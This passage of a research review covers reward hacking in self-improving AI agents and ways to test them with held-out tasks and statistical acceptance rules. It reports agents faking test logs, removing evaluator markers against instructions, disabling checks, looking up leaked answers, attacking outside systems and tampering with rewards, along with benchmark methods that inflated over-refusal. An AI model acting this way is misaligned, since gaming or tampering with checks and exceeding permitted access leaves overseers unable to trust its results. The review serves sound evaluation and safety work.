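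Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by adding visible tests for combinations of features, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. It barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that those agents lacked the ability, and not just the incentive, to make the features work together.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

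There is less evidence from agents that change their own code. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. They found that it sometimes claimed to have run tests it had never run, and wrote fake logs in which the tests passed. The logs stayed in its context, so it continued as if its changes had passed.

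The developers then asked the system to reduce these false claims and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers. Some versions made real progress, but others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and were scored as successful. The fake logs had mainly misled the agent itself, whereas removing the markers was tampering with the evaluator. These cases show that a self-improving agent can tamper with its evaluator, but not how often this happens.

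*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write their own tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model rewrote a program that plays an Atari video game and the tests that grade the program. The researchers measured the real game score separately, on hidden runs with slightly altered game dynamics.

Seven models each played five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than a player making random moves. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests but no points in the game, where random play averages 68.4. Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where the gap was small. The programs lost by 21 points, and random play loses by 20.7 on average.

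Those Pong programs never learned to play. In other runs, the agent learned a skill and then lost it. A Breakout program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100% throughout. The model rewrote the tests along with the program, so a mistaken assumption in one could end up in both. Guo and colleagues don't attribute the mismatch to cheating.

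Stricter rules for the agent's own tests did not solve the problem. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests stronger, and another required a candidate to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of six models finished with lower Breakout scores than with no rule.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit called SEAL, which plays the candidate and the incumbent under the same conditions and rejects the candidate if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its change. Real Breakout scores improved for all six models, from an average of 9.1 to 21.5, but the results varied widely. One model averaged 35.1 over three runs, with a half-range of 26.0.

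That comparison also didn't hold the number of proposals equal. A smaller test with four models did. Its average score was 7.7 with no protection, 15.4 with the audit, and 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the incumbent after a rejection. Most of the gain in that test therefore didn't require a hidden audit, although the same kind of gate had shown no overall benefit in the main experiment.

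There is a theoretical reason to expect such a gate to be unreliable. Let α be the chance that a gate rejects a harmless candidate and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. For any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see, Guo and colleagues prove that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the evidence is distributed for harmless and harmful candidates. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The result doesn't determine how large TV is in practice, and a good set of self-written tests could make it large.

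A hidden audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left the weaker version in place.

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* reports the smallest of these experiments. The agent shops in a simulated online store with a library of simple skills, each made up of four settings, such as a minimum and a maximum price. A language model proposes changes to the settings, and the loop keeps a change if it raises the average reward over 20 test episodes.

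The contrast mentioned earlier, between a gain of 0.0064 on the selection tasks and a loss of 0.0486 on fresh ones, is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The paper's records of its six runs list 17 accepted changes that together raised the selection score by about 0.71, or roughly 0.042 per change, which is more than six times the reported gain. The smaller figure may date from an earlier version of the gate, which wrongly compared a candidate's score on the selection tasks with the incumbent's score on training tasks. In one run, the faulty gate accepted only one change, while the corrected gate accepted six. Larger gains on the selection tasks would sharpen the contrast with fresh tasks, but such a large unexplained discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either figure for the gain. The experiment also used only one model, one kind of task and two runs for each library size.

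### Two findings from outside improvement loops

Neither of the following cases involves a self-improving agent, but both concern how capable models behave towards a score.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of the company's production training environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to exploit them. In simulated tests, it also attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key and tampered with its own reward. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised attacks in these tests. That comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of rewarded exploits from the effect of so much additional training.

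The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no high reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused harmful requests from ordinary users but complied when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. For self-improving agents that retrain their own weights, every round is a graded task, so a habit learned from one faulty test could reappear on the next.

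The other case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, although METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check.

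METR's conclusion about motives is tentative. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents being studied were taking a test, and no process was selecting modified versions of them, so the incident cannot be used to estimate how often self-improving agents hack their rewards.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

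The definition of a hack can completely change the result. The next table applies the KernelBench rule, which requires a public gain without a hidden gain, to four programs from *SpecBench*. It assumes that each started as an empty program that passes no tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap | A hack under the KernelBench rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points | Yes |
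| Genuine C compiler that the search discarded | 53% | 43% | 10 points | No |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 points | No |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points | No |

The last program is a compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a standard set of tests that contain only valid C programs. Almost all of its gap comes from invalid programs that it wrongly accepted. Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too. It could equally be called an oversight in the tests, since they report no sign that Claude exploited the omission.

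Hacking rates also depend on the task, and the ranking of models can reverse between tasks. In the plain loop, Claude-Opus-4.5 had the highest rate of the three models on KernelBench (84.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest (70.5%), but on ALE-Bench GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest (55.7%) and Claude-Opus-4.5 the lowest (33.3%). The ranking also depends on the measure. On KernelBench, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often but had the largest average difference between public and hidden gains. An operator can't assume that these rates apply to an agent that handles benefit claims or to one whose score comes from simulated users.

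How much of the score the agent can see also matters. Guo and colleagues repeated their Breakout experiment, but also showed the agent the audit's numerical scores after a rejection. Real performance was lower for five of the six models and unchanged for the sixth. The largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, was for the model with the most variable results, so its size is uncertain. The hidden scores in the other experiments did not influence the search in this way, because the loops neither showed them to the agent nor used them to choose candidates. An operator who starts accepting changes based on a hidden score gives up part of that protection, even if the agent never sees the score.

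## Held-out tasks

The agent and the proposer try to improve a public score, which they can check as often as they like. The loop keeps or rejects each change based on a hidden score, measured on held-out tasks.

Suppose the benefits office gives the proposer 200 old claims to study and locks another 200 away. The acceptance rule stays the same, except that S is now the score on the locked claims. The office also keeps track of a second number:

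gap = gain on the public claims − gain on the locked claims.

If the incumbent closes 60% of each batch within 7 days, and a candidate closes 75% of the public batch but 65% of the locked one, the candidate gains 15 points on the public batch and 5 on the locked one, a gap of 10 points. The gap suggests the candidate has partly learned the particular claims in the public batch rather than how to handle claims in general. The office might still accept it, because a real gain of 5 points is worth having, but a gap that widens from round to round is a warning sign.

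Small batches make the gap hard to interpret. If the sampling errors in the four scores are independent, the gap in this example has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so a gap of 10 points could be due to chance. With 2,000 claims in each batch, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

### Levels of separation

Held-out tasks can differ from the public ones a little or a lot, and a gain means something different at each distance.

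| What the office holds out | Example | What a gain there suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cases within a task | Other housing claims from the same month | The agent did not just fit the public cases |
| Whole tasks | Claims for a benefit that played no part in choosing changes | The improvement carries over to similar work |
| A family of tasks | Drafting replies to appeals | The improvement is general |
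| Tasks written after the model's training cutoff | Claims under a rule introduced last month | The model is not recalling answers from its training data |

Date is independent of the other three levels, so an office could hold out recent cases, recent tasks or a recent family of tasks. Failures get harder to interpret as the held-out work becomes less like the work the agent was improved on. An agent improved on housing claims may be no better at appeals simply because the two jobs have little in common, which would be no reason to reject the change for housing claims.

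### The two loops of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest example of private scoring in a self-improving agent. It describes AIDE², a system that improves a research agent, meaning an agent that repeatedly edits a program to raise a measured result. All five researchers work at Weco AI, which built the system, and four of them also ran the KernelBench experiments described above.

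In the inner loop, the research agent receives a program and a public score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains. It edits and reruns the program until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers the language model's tokens and the cost of running the program. It then returns one solution of its choice.

In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The new version works through a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, contest-style optimisation and the design of code around language models. The evaluator scores each returned solution on private data and averages the results into a grade,

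g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(xₜ),

where T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution that agent a returned for task t, and rₜ is its private score. The loop keeps the rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far. Because every version has the same budget, it can't win by spending more.

The research agent can't see the grade g, but the outer-loop agent (the proposer) reads the grades of all earlier versions before it writes the next one. This makes g a public score for the outer loop. The private data can therefore show that solutions work beyond the cases used to tune them, which is the lowest level of separation. So Srikanth and colleagues don't treat a rising grade as evidence that the agent has improved on other tasks.

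One run lasted eight days and produced 100 versions, the original and 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of the rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which humans had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The private grade changed some decisions. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that relied on the public score would have kept them. Some of these may have been graded low by chance rather than because they were overfitted. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of about 0.004 to 0.007 in the private grade as small compared with the variation between runs. The seven accepted changes raised the grade by only 0.011 each on average, so some of them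 could also have been accepted by chance.

Measurements vary because the research agent's search takes a different course each time and the evaluation of its result is also noisy. More repetitions would reduce this variation, but testing a candidate already takes far more resources than proposing one.

### Four outside benchmarks and a change in hacking

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the run. Three cover familiar kinds of work: optimisation contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) and machine learning research code (FML-Bench). In the fourth, WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for selection. Higher scores are better, and the margins are one standard error.

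| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After five accepted changes | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After all seven | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the original on all four by more than chance would easily explain, so the loop found real improvements. Some were mundane. The original put its whole history into every prompt, and five of its FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt had grown too long. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for searching.

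The evidence that it beats the human-built agent is weaker. The two are level on FML-Bench and close on MLE-Bench, and the weather result rests on three runs of one task. ALE-Bench shows a clear lead, but the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down original, so it was a weak baseline. The last two accepted changes also raised the private grade without a clear gain anywhere except ALE-Bench.

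Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on 38 held-out cases, each pairing a GPU kernel with a program that trains a model. They counted a case as a hack if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own, but crashed or kept less than half of that gain in the training program. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% after five changes and 32% after seven. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. These rates can't be compared with the 78.5% from the earlier KernelBench study, which used a different rule for counting hacks.

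Hacks fell from 21 of the 38 cases to 12, while the human-built agent had 15. If the cases are independent, the drop of nine is about twice its standard error, and the difference of three from the human-built agent could easily be chance. Because the hack rate is a share of all 38 cases, it would also fall if an agent sped up fewer kernels.

Nobody knows which change caused the drop. One candidate is a fixed instruction in the final agent's prompts, which reminds the model that a private test will score its solution and tells it to prefer robust approaches. If that is the cause, a developer could have got the same benefit by adding a sentence to the prompt. Another change penalised suspiciously high scores when the agent chose among its own solutions. The researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never altered a choice.

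The final agent also patched a faulty scoring script, which had failed a whole task whenever one test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the agent repairing a fault it could have exploited. That may well be right, but it means the agent's code could change how its own held-out score was computed. The patch could also account for part of the rise in the grade. Hard gates are the check for locking the evaluator against such changes, even helpful ones.

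The researchers also tried the half-improved agent as the proposer. Over three runs of 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent proposed the changes. They consider the result inconclusive, so there is no sign yet that the improved agent is better at improving agents.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used more layers of separation in a loop where agents improve other models instead of themselves. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small open model, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and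 sent it to a separate evaluator. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

The public score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. It is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't succeed by specialising in one of them.

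The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw their test cases. For each fault, one more benchmark was hidden entirely, in files that only the evaluator's account could read. It tested the fault in new scenarios, on a different dataset or in a different format. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used unseen text-adventure games from a collection that also supplied public tests. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing, the hidden benchmark tested the model in a new setting, while it was using tools.

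Chen and colleagues kept the mechanism of each fault the same in the public and held-out tests. For example, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so a good held-out score on the first does not imply a good score on the second.

On all ten faults, the method with the best public score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For two further tests, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading methods scored highest on that benchmark. Because this choice depended on the held-out score, the score was no longer an independent test of the chosen method. They therefore used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another, and did not use its results to choose methods. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

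Not all of the public gain carried over to the held-out tasks. For two faults, the researchers audited methods from different points in the public ranking, using Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The audit thus detected little or no improvement from the middle to the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per fault are too few to tell whether the benefit had stopped or only slowed. The audited models may also have been close to the best that their size and half an hour of training allowed.

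Outside the held-out benchmarks, the reported methods also made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They still passed a separate check on general ability because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

#### One public benchmark or several

To test whether the variety of public benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave a team working on prompt injection only one public benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others the team had never used.

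In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams worked on one benchmark each. They proposed 1,188 methods, and the evaluator scored 453. Each team improved on its own benchmark, where the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. When the researchers ran the three winning methods on benchmarks their teams had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. This is the study's clearest evidence for held-out tasks, since the public scores alone would have made every team look successful.

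#### Starting from human ideas

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Thirty runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. In a separate jailbreak experiment, teams whose five agents started from five different ideas explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Both comparisons used the public score that the agents were optimising, so human ideas might still lead to methods that generalise better.

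The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven faults. Anthropic highlights the result for deception, where its automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But each human idea was a single attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' figure upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

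In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri alignment measure, against 72% for the released model. Both the score that the agent optimised and the headline result came from Petri, so the result is not independent evidence, unlike the Petri results in the main study.

### Leaked and looked-up answers

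Withholding the test files doesn't help if the answers, or close copies of the questions, are available elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 10 of them, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, which didn't require access to the test because the benchmark was public. In 26, the most common type, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating they found may not hold for agents that do.

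In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched old test records for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a fault in the scoring.

| Test | What the agents did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
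|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are low, but they come from models now more than a year old. CAISI also measured models taking a test, not a loop that selects for high scores and so can favor even a rare trick. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model CAISI examined tried to guess the secret answer to at least one task.

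Answers can also leak without internet access. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer left by mistake in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real past bugs, Claude Opus 4 searched the project's version history and read changes made after the bug it was meant to fix. Writing tasks after the model's training cutoff stops the model from remembering an answer, but an agent can still look up a solution published later or find one in its working files.

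To see how much looked-up answers can affect performance, the company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks it was using. The models' performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *Background*.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leaked material from the test environment, adding hidden tests with different values to catch memorised answers, and reviewing the agents' records. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but its cybersecurity tests still allow software installation and some approved sites, because a human expert would use them too. Cutting off all access would make those tests harder to cheat on but less like the real work. Testers would face the same choice with a benefits agent that needs to look up current rules.

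### Flaws that the hidden score shares

Even a perfectly secret held-out set can't reveal reward hacking that raises scores equally on public and held-out tasks. The benefits agent that decides claims on less evidence gains 15 points on both the public and held-out claims. The gap between the two gains is zero, so the agent passes the check, although fewer people get a quick decision that lasts.

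To see why, split each score into the true value V, a flaw F that both scores share, and a quirk of the particular cases:

public score = V + F + Q₁

hidden score = V + F + Q₂

Subtracting one gain from the other cancels V and F and leaves only the changes in the quirks. The gap therefore detects overfitting to the public cases but not the shared flaw. The hidden score alone doesn't reveal the flaw either, because F raises that score too.

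CAISI used a non-public version of CVE-Bench that included private tasks, but on some tasks the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. An agent could pass these tasks by flooding the server with data, and keeping tasks secret did not prevent this.

Two benchmarks in the jailbreak experiment, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, reward a model for refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues separately checked for excessive refusal. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%. An operator who optimised for one of these benchmarks and held out the other would probably have seen both scores rise as the model refused more harmless requests.

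Hidden tests caught more in the kernel studies because they measured training speed, not the speed of the kernel alone. A second batch of isolated speed tests would have missed most of the same hacks. The hidden tests in SpecBench were also of a different kind from the visible ones. But Zhao and colleagues define the true objective as the share of hidden tests passed, so their measure of hacking leaves out any requirement that neither set tests.

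The benefits office therefore needs a hidden score that doesn't count a hasty decision as a success. It could have caseworkers reread a small sample of the locked claims, or wait to see which decisions stood. Whichever score it chooses, the protection against overfitting also weakens as the office uses the same locked claims to judge one candidate after another.

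## Reusing the same held-out tasks over many rounds

The proposer can't read the locked test claims, but it still learns something about them from every decision. When the benefits office accepts one candidate and rejects another, the proposer learns which change worked better on those 200 claims and uses that result to build its next candidates. Over many rounds, the agent can come to fit the locked claims even though nobody has seen them. This is adaptive overfitting, which means fitting a fixed test set by using earlier results on it to choose later changes.

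A proposer needs surprisingly little information to overfit the locked claims. Suppose each claim has a yes-or-no answer, and the proposer submits 100 agents that ignore the evidence and answer by arbitrary rules, such as different scramblings of the claim number. Each agent gets roughly half the claims right, and the office reports only whether it got more than half. The proposer keeps the rules that scored above half, reverses the answers of the rest, and combines all 100 by majority vote. On average, the combined agent gets about 71% of the locked claims right, but only 50% of fresh ones.

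Real proposers rarely behave like this, but the possibility weakens any guarantee that must hold for every proposer. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, the guarantee gets exponentially worse in the number of candidates once they can depend on earlier results. For k candidates and n tasks, the possible error grows roughly as √(log k / n) if all the candidates are fixed in advance, and as √(k/n) if each can depend on earlier scores. With 200 candidates and 2,000 tasks, and ignoring constants, the possible error is about 5 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second.

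### Three sources of false acceptance

Adaptation is only one reason why a loop keeps changes that bring no gain. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from two others. Choosing the best of several candidates favours the one with the luckiest score, as in the best-of-eight example above. Testing over many rounds also makes it more likely that a useless change will pass by chance. A test that wrongly accepts 5% of useless candidates will accept at least one out of 20 such candidates 64% of the time.

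Both of these errors occur even if the office draws fresh claims for every round, and the standard remedy is a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons. Adaptation occurs only when tasks are reused, and the stricter threshold doesn't correct for it, because that threshold is valid only if nothing about the test tasks influenced the choice of candidates.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

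Machine learning competitions had this problem before self-improving agents did. Contestants repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard, adjusting each one based on the last score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that releases a new, rounded score only when an entry clearly beats the contestant's previous best.

This would defeat the majority-vote trick. Of 100 arbitrary rules, only about five would set a new record on average, and the proposer couldn't tell which of the others had scored slightly above half. Most of the answers would be "no improvement", so relatively few sequences of answers would be possible, and the hidden tasks could lead the proposer to build relatively few different agents. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the Ladder's guarantee depends on that sequence having a short description.

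The protection weakens when one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and about eightfold each time the permitted error is halved. The same problem would arise in a loop if several proposers shared one held-out set and each had to beat its own best score.

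*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a different approach, the reusable holdout. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden data. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), methods that add noise can support quadratically more queries than plain reuse in the worst case.

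### REUSE and its error budget

Sun and colleagues adapt the idea of limited feedback to self-improving agents in a system called REUSE. The proposer learns nothing about the hidden tasks except which candidate, if any, REUSE accepted. It can freely study a separate development set.

For tasks with a pass or fail result, REUSE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those where both pass or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining task. The paired sign test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well,

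p-value = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊),

where M is the number of tasks on which the two versions differ, n₊ is the number the candidate wins, and Bin(M, ½) is the number of heads in M fair coin flips.

REUSE accepts a candidate only if the p-value is at most half of an error budget δ. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The budget is

δ = α · wₜ · vₚ / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)).

Here α is the operator's limit on the probability of any false acceptance over the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of earlier acceptances, and K is the number of candidates per round. The weights wₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) and vₚ = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divide α across all rounds and all possible numbers of earlier acceptances.

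The denominator accounts for adaptation. The proposer sees only decisions, so each possible history of decisions leads to one set of candidates, which doesn't otherwise depend on the hidden tasks. A correction that covers every possible history therefore covers the one that happens. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, the budget in round 20 after three acceptances is as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
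|---|---|---|
| Weight for round 20 | 1/(20 × 21) | 1/420 |
| Weight for three earlier acceptances | 1/(4 × 5) | 1/20 |
| Share of the total error budget | 0.05/(420 × 20) | 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ways to place three acceptances in 19 rounds | C(19, 3) | 969 |
| Ways to choose the three accepted candidates | 8³ | 512 |
| Comparisons to cover, with eight current candidates | 969 × 512 × 8 | 3,969,024 |
| Budget for each comparison | 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ / 3,969,024 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |

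Such a small budget calls for a large gain. If the two versions differ on a share d of tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect with n tasks is about

√(2dL/n), where L = ln(2/δ).

In this example L is 27.9, so with d = 0.1 the formula gives √(0.2 × 27.9 / 2,000) = 0.053, or 5.3 points, for 2,000 tasks and 2.4 points for 10,000. In round 1 the figure for 2,000 tasks would have been 2.7 points.

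The formula is an approximation, but the exact test is nearly as strict. If the two versions differ on 200 of the 2,000 tasks, the candidate must win at least 150 of them in round 20. A single test with a 5% error rate would require 113.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of acceptance rules, if the threshold rises too slowly, a proposer that sees only accept-or-reject decisions can almost always force a false acceptance. As in the majority-vote example, the proposer collects quirks that happen to suit the hidden tasks and then combines them. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every acceptance rule for pass/fail tasks.

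### Seventy-five false acceptances and an almost equal result

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in a loop that improves a program for classifying forest cover from tabular data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They ran each method 30 times with a reused test set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. They measured real gains on another 50,000 examples that no method could use.

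| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run (2,000) | False acceptances in 30 runs (2,000) | Final gain in points (2,000) | False acceptances in 30 runs (10,000) | Final gain in points (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of the round, if above the incumbent's | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Each candidate tested at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% split evenly over 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
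| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, about a fifth of the plain rule's acceptances were false, yet it finished level with REUSE, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm, at least to accuracy. The worst one lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and because the loop trained every candidate from scratch, a later change could replace a bad setting without any damage carrying over. Even after 200 rounds of choosing by score, the reused test overstated the plain rule's final gain by only 0.43 points.

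A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues removed REUSE's hidden test but told the proposer that every candidate had passed it. The ten runs produced six false acceptances, but the final gains did not differ significantly from those with the test.

The averages in the table also don't show how much the REUSE runs with 2,000 examples varied. Four found unusually good settings and gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while the other 26 averaged 6.5. It isn't clear whether REUSE's way of searching or luck produced those four. The median run did slightly better without the guarantee, gaining 7.2 points under the plain rule and 6.9 under REUSE.

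REUSE's proposer instead scored each draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the reused test only when it looked clearly better than the current version. In ten further runs with the same settings, it made about four submissions per run. Only those submissions count towards t, so the budget never came near 10⁻¹². With one candidate per submission, a fourth test after three acceptances has a budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, which is enough to detect a gain of about 3.1 points if the versions differ on 10% of 2,000 tasks. When the researchers tested one candidate on the reused set in every round, acceptances fell from 3.2 to 1.0 per run. Much of REUSE's success therefore came from having a development set ten times the size of the reused test.

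The near-tie suggests that false acceptances do little harm when bad changes are small and easy to replace, and when the score covers what matters. They might still matter to the benefits office. If a change lowered true value by 0.89 points, 89 fewer people would get a quick decision that lasts in each month the change stayed in place.

### Error limits per change and per run

REUSE is stricter than necessary if an operator can accept an occasional useless change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the chance of error for each candidate instead of for the whole run. It also compares the two versions on the same tasks, but treats the comparison as a series of bets. PACE starts with a balance of 1 and bets half of its current balance on the candidate at each task where the versions' results differ. A win multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as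 the balance reaches 20, for example after it wins the first eight bets.

A useless candidate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that stake, so PACE can check after every task and stop early without raising its error rate. But 100 useless candidates could lead to up to five false acceptances on average. The calculation also assumes that the proposer hasn't adapted the candidate to the test tasks, which PACE examines experimentally but doesn't prove.

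The experiments improved the prompts of small language models using 40 reused test problems. When the researcher planted a harmful instruction for the proposer to find and remove, PACE accepted that repair and nothing else. A plain rule that accepted any higher score made about three changes per run, 30–42% of them false. When no large gain was available, the plain rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, mostly false. The weakest model lost 4.9 points, while the strongest lost nothing even though all of its accepted changes were false. In a version where the planted instruction did less harm, the plain rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

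PACE can miss modest gains because it always bets half the stake on each task. At that bet size, the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks where its result differs from the current agent's. If the results differ on 10% of tasks, a candidate that wins 60% of those improves the agent by 2 points, but PACE would usually reject it however many tasks it had. Smaller bets would solve this problem, unlike the larger test set that the paper recommends for small gains.

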